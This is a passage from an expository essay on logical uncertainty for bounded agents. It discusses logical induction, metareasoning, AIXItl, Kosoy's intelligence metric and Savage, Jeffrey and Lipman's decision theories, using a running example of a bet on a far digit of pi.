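so if any one trader could make unlimited gains, the firm could too. But the algorithm sets prices at which the firm never gains more than a dollar, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

The resulting prices resemble a weighted average of expert opinions. If a trader with a weight of ¾ orders 0.5 − *p* shares and one with a weight of ¼ orders 0.9 − *p*, the firm orders 0.6 − *p*, and the price is 60 cents. Traders who bet badly use up their budgets and lose influence, while those who bet well can afford larger trades.

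### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues prove many results from this criterion, often by describing a trader who would make a fortune if the result were false. For instance, the price of each statement converges, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are coherent, with theorems priced at a dollar and contradictions at zero.

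Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement, since a program could meet the part about theorems by pricing every statement at zero and correcting each price when a proof appeared. The more useful results concern the price on day *n* of the *n*th statement in a sequence, possibly long before that statement is proved. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, takes longer and longer on larger inputs, and has no general proof that it behaves like this. The day-*n* price of "on input *n* it prints 0, 1 or 2" still approaches a dollar as *n* grows. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy when the price was too low, wait for the program to finish and collect the dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

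The main theorem for the bet on pi is about *pseudorandom* sequences of statements. A sequence is pseudorandom with frequency *p* if a proportion *p* of its statements is true in the long run, both overall and in every subsequence that an efficient method could pick out using the market's prices. The price of the *n*th statement on day *n* then approaches *p*. Suppose the *n*th statement is that the 10ⁿth digit of pi is odd. If the digits have no pattern that an efficient method could use, the price approaches 50 cents, and the price of "the 10ⁿth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. The theorem doesn't prove that pi's digits lack such a pattern. But the market doesn't need to be given the frequencies, because it learns them from earlier digits.

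Market prices also come to reflect logical relations. If exactly one of several statements in each group is provably true, their prices on day *n* come to add up to a dollar, even when nobody can tell which one it is. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying a share in each whenever the total was too low. The ten possible values of a far digit therefore end up at about ten cents each, which matches their frequencies and makes the total a dollar. In the example of A and B, a trader who knows of such equivalences would push the two prices together, and traders who had learned how often statements of both kinds are true would push the common price towards that frequency.

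The results on calibration have to allow for the problem with the coins. Among statements priced near 80 cents, the proportion that are true either converges to 80 per cent or keeps returning close to it. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which one statement is about the parity of a far digit of pi, the next ten are all about the parity of another, the next hundred about a third, and so on. A price of 50 cents is sensible for all of them, even if the last billion statements were all true. A stronger version of the theorem on pseudorandom sequences covers this case by using EvOp's remedy, which is to measure frequencies only on statements spaced widely enough for the earlier answers to be known. It shows that the price approaches 50 cents here too.

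The theorems on self-trust supply a standard for how credences should change through thinking alone, which Good's account of changing credences lacked. In the long run, today's price matches today's expectation of the price on any later day that the market can efficiently name. If the market's expected price for next month is 70 cents, today's price moves to 70 cents. Roughly, the market's credence in a statement, conditional on its later giving that statement at least 95 per cent, is already at least 95 per cent. The exceptions involve statements about the market itself, such as "the price of this statement on day *n* will be below 80 cents". The price of that statement approaches 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

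Logical inductors can also learn about the physical world. If we add symbols to the language that the axioms don't mention, and let the *i*th one stand for "the *i*th observation is a 1", then the limiting probability of any string of observations *x* is greater than *C* · M(*x*), where *C* is a positive constant and M is Solomonoff's measure. So in the limit a logical inductor predicts ordinary data about as well as Solomonoff induction does, and it also gives a positive probability to all the axioms of Peano arithmetic together. Logical induction was designed for mathematics but also covers learning from experience, as Soares hoped a good theory of logical uncertainty would. The forum participant had instead expected a general method of learning from experience to cover mathematics.

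A logical inductor can't fully meet one natural requirement on ordinary learning, that an agent's credence in a generalisation about all numbers should approach 1 as it checks more and more cases without finding an exception. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that if the credence in a generalisation always equals the limit of the credences that its first *n* cases all hold, then coherent credences must be 1 for every truth of arithmetic and 0 for every falsehood. No program can approach such credences in the limit. A logical inductor doesn't satisfy this condition. It comes to expect that no proof of a contradiction from Peano's axioms will turn up within any length that a program can compute, but its credence that there is no such proof of any length stays below 1.

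### The missing rates of convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but "ultimately impractical". Testing a single set of prices for fifty statements may require checking 2⁵⁰ (about a thousand trillion) assignments of truth values, and the algorithm may have to test an enormous number of sets. It also doesn't determine which statements are worth thinking about.

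The other main weakness, which a faster computer wouldn't remove, is that the theorems are about the long run. After some day *N*, the price of the *n*th statement on day *n* stays close to the right value, but the theorems put no useful limit on *N*. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor would still be one if its prices on any finite number of days were replaced with any others. In the sequence about the 10ⁿth digit of pi, for example, the ten-billionth digit comes up on day ten, and a logical inductor could price the ticket at nothing that day.

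In 2016, a reviewer of MIRI's work made a similar complaint about inductive coherence. The reviewer wanted to know whether a given system was behaving reasonably now, and gave work on Q-learning as an example of such research. Q-learning, a popular way of training systems by reward, tends to overestimate how good a situation is, and researchers found a modified version that corrects this and performs better. Soares agreed such work was valuable but thought machine-learning researchers would do it anyway. MIRI was trying to extend ideal Bayesian reasoning to the outputs of programs, and since the existing ideals were uncomputable, he counted even an extremely slow algorithm as progress.

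Better mathematics could help only to a limited extent. Mercier and colleagues prove that no program can approach coherent credences over arithmetic steadily from below or steadily from above. At best, a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually converges, with no general way to tell how far off the current guess is, or in which direction. They call this "wholly unsatisfying", and contrast it with statistical methods for large samples, which come with guarantees about how fast the error shrinks. The result applies to logical inductors because their limiting prices are coherent credences of this kind. It rules out a general bound on how far the current price is from its limit, but not bounds for particular kinds of statement, such as those about digits of pi.

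### What each side gains

Logical induction supports the view that logical uncertainty can have a theory of its own, because its criterion doesn't mention the agent's goals or decisions. The market's dollars are only used to score bets, so an agent that wanted to win bets on pi would get the same credences as one that wanted to lose them. Unlike Hacking's repair of probability theory, logical induction also gives a reason to prefer a credence of 0.5 to one of 0.99 for far digits of pi in general, even if it implies nothing definite about the ten-billionth digit.

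The forum participant was still right about a good deal. A logical inductor learns from a stream of results, much as they proposed, and uses the same kind of credence for mathematics as for the weather. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a Solomonoff-style approach and note that it strongly resembles popular machine-learning methods that combine many predictors. Like Solomonoff induction, which requires choosing a programming language, it involves an arbitrary choice, since the order of the list determines which traders start with the most weight. I think the claim that there is only one kind of uncertainty survives, but that existing methods do not already handle it, because an approximation to Solomonoff induction would not have dealt with the axioms and a standard weighted average would have followed the gamblers.

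More recent work applies the criterion where nobody intends to run the original algorithm. *Math for AI safety* (2026) applies it to programs that can read each other's code and cooperate only if they can prove that the other will. Such a program either finds the proof by its deadline or doesn't. The price of a bet on "my opponent cooperates" would give it a credence to act on while it was still searching. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) turns a similar idea into a way of training language models, in which a bettor with limited computing power learns to find profitable bets against the model's credences. A designer who trained a model this way would rely on ordinary learning to produce good credences about unproved statements, but would need the theory to decide what to reward.

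## Whether defining the best bounded agent tells it how to reason

Russell and Subramanian define the best program for a machine without mentioning credences. An advocate of expected utility can conclude that nobody needs a theory of credences in mathematical statements, because the best program will bet on digits of pi as well as that machine can. A proponent of a separate theory can reply that the definition only describes what a good theory should achieve. Knowing that some program earns the most from ten billion bets on pi doesn't help anyone write it.

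The answer depends partly on who is asking. A designer with a year and a large computer wants to know which program to install, while an agent with a minute to act has to decide how to use that minute. In *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (2016), Andrew Critch, who worked on logical induction, posed a strict form of the agent's question. He asked how you should manage your beliefs and decisions if you have exactly one gigabyte of memory, a one-gigahertz processor and a one-terabyte disk. He ruled out using far more hardware to search for the best program and then running that program. The whole procedure, including the work of specifying it, has to fit within the limits.

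### Deciding how to decide

An agent that tries to choose its own computations runs into a regress. Suppose it has two quick calculations available before deciding on the bet that wins ten dollars if the digit is even and loses eight if it is odd. One would improve the decision by 0.4 and the other by nothing, but the agent can't tell which is which without studying them. Picking one at random gains 0.2 on average. Studying them and then running the better one gains 0.4 minus the value of the time spent studying, so studying is worthwhile if that time is worth less than 0.2. But working this out also took time, and the agent could have asked beforehand whether that was worthwhile.

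*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) gives a regress as a reason to doubt that metareasoning can explain bounded rationality. If an agent subtracts the cost of evaluating each plan from that plan's utility, it has a new quantity to maximise. Finding the maximum has its own cost, which the agent should also subtract, and so on. In daily life people stop at some point, and Lin (2014) describes the philosophical problem as explaining what makes it rational to stop.

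Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, took up Savage's open question of whether accounting for the effort of thinking within the theory would lead to paradox. In one of his examples, an agent can take 100 dollars or a prize worth nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and 200 dollars if it isn't. Like the agent with the program for pi, this agent has all the information it needs but doesn't know the answer. Lipman therefore treats the prize as random from the agent's point of view. He lets the agent regard even logically inconsistent states of the world as possible, and thinking eliminates some of these states.

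Lipman then builds up the agent's options in levels:

1. Start with the actions, and with the agent's uncertainty about how good they are.
2. Add every procedure for reducing that uncertainty, such as testing the number on a calculator.
3. Add the agent's uncertainty about those procedures, since it may not know how long the test takes or whether the calculator can handle 500 digits.
4. Add every procedure for reducing the new uncertainty, such as consulting a book of algorithms, and continue in the same way.

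The regress ends if this process reaches a set of options that already includes every available way to reduce the agent's uncertainty about those options. The agent then has no larger set to consider, so it takes whichever option it perceives as best.

The sequence of levels numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on leads to such a set if each computation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many aspects of the agent's uncertainty, and if the number of steps is limited. An agent with a minute and an ordinary computer plausibly meets all three conditions. Without them, the sequence can fail to close. For example, a procedure that uses a computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on without end doesn't belong to any numbered level, so it is still a new option after all of them. Lipman therefore continues the sequence beyond the finite numbers and proves that a long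 enough sequence always closes.

That result still needs a limit on how much of the agent's uncertainty a single computation can draw on, though the limit can be infinite. If every function of the state of the world counted as a possible computation, there would always be more computations than states, so the states could never represent all of the agent's uncertainty about its options.

Lipman's theorem supports the case for expected utility by showing that one can consistently describe an agent as both limited and choosing the best option it perceives, taking the effort of thinking into account. The agent doesn't have to work through the levels itself, because they are part of how the economist constructs the model.

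But the theorem takes the agent's perceptions as given. If the agent thinks that the 500-digit number is probably prime, it takes the 100 dollars, and if it thinks otherwise, it may take the prize; both choices fit the model. Lipman says that the proof doesn't show how to construct the final set of options or how to derive an agent's perceptions from the facts of its problem, and he calls the formation of priors an important and difficult problem. He adds that such an agent can be sensitive to how a problem is written down. It will probably notice if the second of 45,000 strategies is always better than the first, but it may not notice if the better strategy is in the 20,000th row. So the theorem answers Savage's worry about paradox, but it doesn't explain where the credence of one half for the digit of pi comes from.

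### The difficulty of choosing what to compute

A consistent description of the best choice of computations can still be useless to an agent that can't find that choice in time. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003) that finding the best choice is hard even in some very simple settings.

One of their examples is a newspaper company that receives its orders at midnight and has to plan its delivery routes in three cities by 5 a.m. It has default routes, which a program can improve given time, and it knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city and save 4. One more hour changes the whole plan, so the company can't find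 the best six-hour plan by extending the best five-hour one.

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that deciding whether a given total saving is possible is NP-complete. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, the problem of packing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The difficulty disappears if each additional hour on a city saves no more than the hour before, but many programs don't meet this condition because they make no visible progress at first.

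In another example, a robot comes to a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. Any other attempt to cross destroys the robot, so it has to be certain before it tries. It can check whether it is indoors, whether a dropped object makes a sound, and whether it can walk around the gap. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because only that test can settle the matter on its own. If it has time for two, it should drop the object first and choose the second test according to the result. That plan has an expected value of 5/12, while starting with either of the other tests gives at most 1/3. The general problem of choosing such tests is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of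 memory and unlimited time. The same mathematics applies if the tests are computations.

These results count against the idea that a maximiser deals with its limits automatically, since in general it can't work out the best use of its time. They count equally against the opposite view, that good credences are the main thing an agent needs. The newspaper company knows exactly what its computations will achieve, but it still faces a hard problem in allocating them.

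However, the proofs concern the exact optimum in the worst case, and Conitzer and Sandholm say they don't intend them as an argument against metareasoning. An agent might use a method that is usually fast, or one that is always fast and nearly optimal. Metareasoning is also much easier for some kinds of problem. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) proves that, for a common class of planning problems, the time metareasoning takes is at most polynomial in the time the planning program takes. Even then, metareasoning takes too much time to ignore, so the agent has to divide its time between planning and metareasoning. Choosing that division is a further problem of the same kind.

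Designers have an advantage over the agent because they can make choices before it has to act. For example, Russell and Subramanian's mail-sorting machine never had to choose a sequence of networks, since its designers had chosen one before the first letter arrived. The hardness results matter most for an agent that meets problems its designers didn't prepare it for.

### A search through all short programs

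Marcus Hutter has studied what happens when a machine itself searches for the best program. His AIXI is an idealised agent that uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its actions and takes the one with the highest expected reward. Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI is uncomputable, so *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) included a limited version, AIXI*tl*, which Hutter also describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. AIXI*tl* competes with all programs that are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps to choose each action.

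Each of these programs outputs an action together with an estimate of the reward that it will go on to earn. AIXI*tl* follows the program with the highest estimate, which would be a bad rule if programs could output any number they liked. It therefore considers only programs for which it has a proof that the estimate never exceeds the true value, meaning the expected reward by AIXI's ideal calculation. The procedure is as follows:

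1. Generate every string of symbols of a chosen length *m*, and check which of them are proofs that some program never overestimates its own value.
2. Keep the programs that these proofs are about, and discard any that are longer than *l*.
3. Each time an action is due, run all the remaining programs for *t* steps. If a program hasn't finished by then, treat its estimate as 0.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate.

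Hutter proves that AIXI*tl*'s estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits with a soundness proof of length *m* or less. He writes that the algorithm is a solution "if there exists a computable solution to some or all AI problems at all".

AIXI*tl* takes on the order of 2*ˡ* · *t* steps to choose one action. For programs of only 100 binary digits, far too short to do anything interesting, that is about 10³⁰ times as long as running one of them. The search for proofs happens only once but takes on the order of *m*² · 2*ᵐ* steps, and *m* is typically much larger than *l*. With *m* = 1,000, this is about 10³⁰⁷ steps. AIXI*tl* therefore matches programs that would run on a vastly slower machine, but it isn't the best program for the machine it runs on. It also relies on the method that Critch excluded. Hutter concedes that the work seems to have "transferred the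 AI problem just to a different level", though he considers reducing the problem to questions about computation real progress.

A faster computer would not remove the other drawback, which shows up in the bet on pi. If the reward is the money the agent has at the end, declining the four-dollar ticket gives 4, and buying it gives 10 or 0. Once AIXI, which has unlimited time, has seen enough of pi's digits, it values buying at nearly 10 if the ten-billionth digit is odd and nearly 0 if it is even. A program might buy tickets on far digits and always value doing so at 5. That is a sensible estimate for an agent with a minute, but it is too high whenever the digit is even, so AIXI*tl* rejects the program. To avoid rejection, a program that hasn't worked out the digit can value buying at little more than 0 and declining at close to 4. AIXI*tl* therefore declines, even if the ticket costs one dollar,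 unless *m* is large enough for the initial search to include a proof of what the digit is.

The definition of AIXI*tl* doesn't mention credences in mathematical statements, but the agent still has to treat unproved statements somehow, and it ends up assuming the worst about them. Hutter lists a more general form of this limitation: AIXI*tl* is superior only to programs that can justify their actions with high estimates. A program might choose well but take far too long to prove that it does.

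A related criticism came up in a debate about how precise a theory of rational thought could be. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for the view that reasoning is more like momentum, which physicists define exactly, than like biological fitness. One participant in the later discussion defended Bayesian decision theory and AIXI as useful ideals but thought AIXI*tl* was the wrong way to adapt them to limited agents, because it forces something uncomputable into a computable form. This participant thought logical induction became computable by solving new problems that arose along the way. The bet on pi supports the criticism, because AIXI*tl* measures its candidates against what an agent with unlimited time would expect, whereas a logical inductor's prices only have to withstand traders whose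 time is also limited.

### A function that includes the cost of thinking

In 2014, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of intelligent agents, offered a better version of the reduction to maximisation. *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (UDT stands for updateless decision theory) introduced her "updateless intelligence metric", which scores every program that one could load into a robot. She suggested reading the metric as the answer to the question "what should I program into my robot?"

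To find the score of a program *Q*, one considers many hypotheses *H* about how the universe works, with more weight for shorter ones and for those that agree longer with a rough initial model. For each hypothesis, one asks how good the universe would be if the robot contained *Q*:

score(*Q*) = Σ weight(*H*) · E[*U* | *H*, and the robot contains *Q*].

In each hypothesis, the robot is a physical part of the universe, so its computations take time and have side effects. A slow program scores badly if the bookmaker leaves before it answers. In a discussion of what updateless decision theory leaves unsolved, someone objected that the theory doesn't explain how an agent can reason with a model much smaller than the world. Kosoy replied that she couldn't write down the optimal program of a given length, but that the function she proposed to maximise already accounted for everything, including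 limited computing resources.

This metric formalises the 2011 commenter's position. As an answer to the designer's question, it has advantages over AIXI*tl*, because it scores programs by what they achieve and doesn't require them to prove anything about themselves. But it still needs a theory of logical uncertainty. A complete hypothesis about the universe already determines which program the robot contains, so comparing two programs under the same hypothesis requires a counterpossible supposition. The score therefore depends on credences in mathematical statements that are refutable in principle.

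Kosoy's original metric gets these credences from a method that Benja Fallenstein had already proposed. Begin by tossing a fair coin for every statement to decide whether it is true. If the results contain a contradiction that one can derive in *D* symbols or fewer, toss all the coins again, and repeat until they contain none. The credence in a statement *s* is its probability of being true at the end of this process:

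P*ᴅ*(*s*) = P₀(*s* | no contradiction of length *D* or less),

where P₀ is the probability from the first toss.

If *D* is smaller than the length of the statement "the ten-billionth digit of pi is a 7", no contradiction within the limit can involve the statement, and its credence is one half. If *D* covers the short arguments that the digit has exactly one of ten values, the credence falls to about one tenth, because the coin tosses are symmetric across the ten values. If *D* covers the whole computation of the digit, the credence becomes 0 or 1. The method thus gives the one tenth in Dai's puzzle about pi, but from symmetry instead of experience. Readers also questioned whether the credences in undecidable statements converge as *D* grows. Kosoy answered that this didn't matter for the metric as long as the utility function was computable, and her next version used a different model of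 logical uncertainty.

The metric uses the credences of whoever is scoring the programs, which need not match the agent's. Kosoy sets *D* for each hypothesis as high as possible without allowing one to refute the supposition that the robot contains *Q*, regardless of the agent's one-minute time limit. If *D* is high enough to settle the ten-billionth digit, the metric, like Russell and Subramanian's definition, favours a credence of one half only across many bets.

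Kosoy later treated computational limits as an open problem, listing them first among the key problems in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). She notes that limiting the running time of the programs AIXI uses as hypotheses typically gives agents that are computable but still far too slow. Fast methods exist for some much simpler families of hypotheses, but those families can't represent the real world well and exclude irreversible mistakes, such as walking off a cliff. The function to be maximised may well take limited resources into account, but nine years after proposing it Kosoy was still looking for a way to build an agent that maximises it efficiently.

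### A belief state computed once

An agent can also stop the regress by letting one early set of beliefs determine everything it does later. Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* attributes an idea of this kind to Paul Christiano and calls it a "small prior". The agent computes a finite belief state once and uses it to decide which computations to run next. Those computations determine what it does after that, and so on. In the bet on pi, the initial state might contain a credence of one half that a far digit is odd and an estimate that the program takes an hour. From these, the agent could adopt a policy: run the program if there is time, and otherwise buy any ticket for less than five dollars.

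This gives the agent's question a definite answer. The agent never has to ask whether its first computation was worthwhile, because it didn't choose that computation. Benson-Tilsen adds that the agent would probably be stable, meaning it would have no reason to rewrite itself to make later decisions differently, since everything it does later already follows from what it considered best at the start.

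But Benson-Tilsen calls this stability somewhat trivial. An initial state with a credence of 0.99 that every far digit is odd would be just as stable, and the agent would go on overpaying for tickets. The designer can say only that the agent will later do whatever is best according to its initial state. If that state leads it to run a million further computations and act on the results, the designer may have no idea what it will do. An advocate of the by-product view can accept this as long as the agent performs well, but it is a serious objection for designers who, like Soares and Fallenstein, want to know beforehand why the agent will behave well.

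Benson-Tilsen allows that a small prior would be acceptable if it could learn from later computations and its designers understood it well enough. To check whether a prior meets that standard, the designers would have to know what it means to learn well from computations. The definition of the best program doesn't specify this. The guarantees for logical inductors hold only in the long run, so they provide little assurance about a belief state that the agent computes once at the start.

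## Whether beliefs can be worked out apart from goals

People who want a separate theory of logical uncertainty assume that one can say which credences are good without knowing what the agent wants. Logical induction is their best evidence, because its criterion doesn't mention the agent's goals. Control theory's separation principle justifies a similar split between estimating and acting for some machines. For a bounded agent, whether the split is justified depends on how much computation it still needs to choose an action once it has good credences.

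### From prices to decisions

A logical inductor has no way to concentrate on the statements that matter for a decision. An agent with a minute to consider the four-dollar ticket needs a good credence about one digit of pi, but the algorithm runs traders that bet on all of mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues list this as an open problem. They imagine a separate program that directs the computing and queries a partly trained inductor about which mathematical facts are related to the question. The program would sometimes train the inductor further, when it judged that to be the best use of its time. It would need information about the stakes, so the agent's goals would determine what the agent thought about, even if they didn't affect what counted as a good credence.

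It would also have to know what a given amount of thinking is likely to achieve. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory of logical inductors sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task will need. Horvitz and colleagues could calculate the value of more computing in their medical example because they had records of how fast the bounds on a probability converged, but logical induction does not supply such figures.

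Even an agent that knew which statement's price it wanted would have trouble computing it. Traders can base their orders for one statement on the prices of any others, so the algorithm has to find all of a day's prices together. One could arrange the statements in layers by length and let the price of a statement depend only on earlier prices and on those of statements no longer than itself. The agent could then price a new statement by solving a finite number of finite problems. Each trader would need a separate budget for each layer, since it might otherwise overspend on the infinitely many statements that somebody could ask about. But the price of a short statement could no longer respond to the current price of a longer one that bears on it.

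It is harder to work out what would be true if a finished computation had come out differently. Benson-Tilsen notes that once a computation has printed 0, an inductor gives no reasonable answer about what it would have believed if the result had been 1. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. If someone had asked a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if the theorem were false, the mathematician would have talked about elliptic curves with unusual properties. Now that the theorem has been proved, the rules of logic allow any answer, including that 1 = 2. An inductor's beliefs about what would follow from a false statement are probably sensible while the disproof is still a long way off, but Garrabrant and colleagues have no theorem that guarantees this. An agent needs that guarantee to compare actions, because it has to consider what would happen if it took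 actions that it will not take.

### Whether the same method works for choices

Logical induction weakens the Dutch book argument by counting only bookmakers with limited computing power. Expected utility theory has similar arguments, called money pumps. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, but prefers a lottery between A and C to the same lottery with B in place of A. If it holds the lottery with B, it will pay a penny to swap it for the lottery with A. If A comes up, it will pay another penny to exchange A for B. It has then paid two pennies for B, which it could have had for nothing by keeping its original lottery. Perhaps counting only the money pumps an efficient program could find would give a theory of bounded choice, just as the weakened Dutch book argument gave a theory of bounded belief.

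In an online discussion of the foundations of decision theory, researchers debated whether beliefs can be worked out apart from goals. A sceptic objected that nobody had discovered logical inductors by thinking about Dutch books, and that people had noticed the connection afterwards, but soon admitted to not really standing behind it. The sceptic's main argument was that logical uncertainty is about probability theory with limited resources, so it made sense that weakening an argument for probability would help, whereas choosing is difficult because the agent is part of the world it is choosing about. Weakening the money-pump argument would produce an agent with preferences over worlds that contain it. Expected utility theory combined with a logical inductor nearly provides that already, and the resulting agent still can't sensibly suppose that it takes an action it won't take.

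The proposer replied that explaining a result can be productive even after it has been discovered. For example, machine learning researchers had worked out why a family of classifiers performed well, and the explanation led to new algorithms. The proposer also hoped for a decision theory for logically uncertain agents that stays consistent over time and has no arbitrary setting for how long to run the inductor. This would be more limited than a full theory of agents that are part of their world.

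The sceptic also thought that ordinary expected utility theory was well understood, while the proposer thought the two best-known arguments for it were circular. The Dutch book argument assumes that agents bet by expected utility and concludes that their credences should obey the probability axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument assumes those probabilities and concludes that agents should maximise expected utility. To avoid the circle, a theory has to derive both the probability axioms and expected utility maximisation from something else.

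### Probability and utility from the same preferences

Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts. An act yields a consequence in each possible state of the world. Suppose an agent would rather have ten dollars if the ten-billionth digit of pi is odd than ten dollars if it rains tomorrow. Savage concludes that the agent considers an odd digit more probable than rain. One of his postulates requires the agent to rank the two bets the same way for any other prize it wants. Comparing "the digit is odd" with many other events, such as runs of coin tosses, then narrows the agent's credence to a single number. With the probabilities known, preferences among gambles reveal the utilities.

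The number is unique only if a prize is worth the same in every state. Compare an agent that gives credence one half to "odd" with an agent that gives it credence one third but values every dollar twice as much if the digit is odd. For a bet that pays *x* dollars on odd and *y* on even, the agents calculate

½*x* + ½*y* and ⅓ × 2*x* + ⅔*y* = ⅔(*x* + *y*).

Both formulas rank all such bets in the same order, so no one could distinguish the agents by their choices among bets on the digit. Each agent will pay up to five dollars for a ticket that pays ten dollars if it wins.

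In a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1965, the separation is weaker still. Jeffrey drops the distinction between states and consequences, and lets an agent give both a credence P and a value V to every statement. The value measures how welcome the news would be that the statement is true. If A and B are incompatible, the value of "A or B" is the average

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] ÷ [P(A) + P(B)].

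The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that preferences which satisfy certain axioms always have a representation of this form, but usually they have many. Take an agent that has just bought the four-dollar ticket, so that "odd" is worth 6 to it and "even" is worth −4. Multiply the credence in each statement by 0.9 + 0.1V, and divide its value by the same factor:

| Statement | Original credence | Original value | New credence | New value |
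|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | ½ | 6 | ¾ | 4 |
| Even | ½ | −4 | ¼ | −8 |
| Odd or even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Credence times value is 3 for "odd" and −2 for "even" in both versions. The change also preserves the agent's preference order among all more detailed statements, provided none has a value of −9 or less. An observer who knew all of the agent's preferences could not tell whether it gave "odd" a credence of one half or three quarters. In Jeffrey's theory, preferences determine credences only if the agent's values have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

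These results are about what an observer can infer from an agent's preferences, so they don't show that good credences depend on goals. About half of pi's known digits are odd, whatever anyone prefers. A standard that requires credences to match such frequencies, as logical induction does in the long run, favours a credence of one half over three quarters. A separate theory of credences is therefore still useful despite the ambiguity.

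The ambiguity matters in practice, though, when an agent's way of forming beliefs is partly arbitrary. In Garrabrant's example, an agent misled by a rich betting strategy keeps taking five dollars instead of ten, just as it would if it preferred five. The order in which the algorithm lists its betting strategies then affects the agent's choices as a preference would.

Jeffrey's theory appeals to some researchers because an agent can value a statement without being able to value a complete history of the universe. For example, an agent might care only about whether anyone ever presses a certain button. No finite amount of observation could show that nobody ever will, but the agent can still value the news that someone will press it this year. Some of these values cannot be calculated exactly. If somebody picks a program at random and will press the button if the program halts, no program can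 compute the probability of a press, so none can compute the situation's value to the agent. The agent can only revise its estimate as it thinks. Good allowed for this when he wrote about "dynamic" utilities as well as dynamic probabilities. If thinking changes estimates of value as well as probabilities, a theory of bounded belief covers only part of what a bounded agent has to revise.

### Expected utility over impossible worlds

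Savage and Jeffrey both assume logical omniscience. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, dropped the assumption and still derived probabilities and utilities from preferences. In his example, someone chooses between 100 dollars and a box that holds 200 dollars unless the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is a 1. If the digit is not a 1, the box holds 200 dollars in every consistent state of the world, so the standard theory cannot represent the person's uncertainty.

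The natural repair is to add inconsistent states, which philosophers call impossible worlds, and apply Savage's theory to the larger set. Lipman gives three reasons against this:

- It requires the agent to compare far more acts. If the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, and thinks each could have any value, the model needs at least 100,000 states where only one is truly possible.
- Somebody has to justify including each strange state, such as one where 200 times 1 is not 200.
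- Savage's theory needs the agent to have sensible preferences after learning any event. Nobody has sensible preferences after learning that envelope *a* holds ten dollars more than *b*, *b* ten dollars more than *c*, and *c* ten dollars more than *a*.

Lipman instead works backwards from how the agent responds to consistent information. Suppose the ten-billionth digit of pi is odd, and the agent could be told either "it will rain tomorrow" or "it will rain tomorrow if the digit is odd, and stay dry if it is even". The two messages are logically equivalent, given the facts about pi, but an agent that hasn't computed the digit will bet heavily on rain only after the first. The construction therefore adds an impossible world in which the digit is even, the weather is dry and the second message is true. That world would be unnecessary if the agent responded to both messages in the same way.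 The agent's preferences determine which equivalences it recognises, and Lipman adds just enough impossible worlds to make the others fail.

The theorem assumes that a utility function can represent the agent's preferences after each message, and that the agent is consistent about what information each message already contains. Roughly, a message contains a fact for the agent if adding the fact would not change its preferences. Consistency requires that if one message contains a second, and the second contains a third, then the first contains the third. It also requires that a message that contains each of several facts contains all of them together. Under these conditions and one further technical condition, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility over the enlarged set of worlds.

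Lipman points out that an agent with a fixed amount of time can easily fail these conditions. Suppose an agent needs fifty seconds to work out G from fact F, and another fifty to work out H from G. With a minute to think, it reaches G if told F and H if told G, but if told only F, it runs out of time before it reaches H. The theorem therefore excludes exactly the kind of agent Yudkowsky calls "temporally bounded".

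The formal model also has trouble with a direct bet on a digit. Lipman still defines an act by its consequences in the truly possible states. If the digit is odd, a ticket on "odd" pays ten dollars in all of them, so in the model the ticket and ten dollars in cash are the same act. Bets on rain avoid this problem because rain and dry weather are both possible. In his conclusion, Lipman suggests defining acts in terms of statements instead of states, which would let the agent distinguish the ticket from the cash.

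Lipman's theorem gives only limited support to the view that logical uncertainty reduces to expected utility. It shows that expected utility can describe some agents that miss logical consequences. But it derives the probabilities from the agent's existing preferences, so an agent that overpays for every bet that depends on a far digit can satisfy the conditions as well as a sensible one. The method even represents agents that recognise all logical equivalences but violate the sure-thing principle, one of the main ideas behind Savage's theory. The enlarged set of worlds is also not unique. Lipman says it makes no sense to ask how an agent carries out the calculation, because the calculation only describes what the agent manages to do. The theorem can therefore describe what a bounded agent chose to pay for a ticket, but it can't help the agent decide.

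### When learning a fact acts like a change of goals

A different argument against separating beliefs from goals concerns an agent's plans for its later self. Suppose a predictor that can forecast the agent's behaviour perfectly makes an offer based on the ten-billionth digit of pi. If the digit is odd, the predictor will ask the agent for 100 dollars. If it is even, the predictor will pay the agent 10,000 dollars, provided that the agent would have handed over the 100 if the digit had been odd. Before anyone has computed the digit, being an agent that pays is worth

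½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950.

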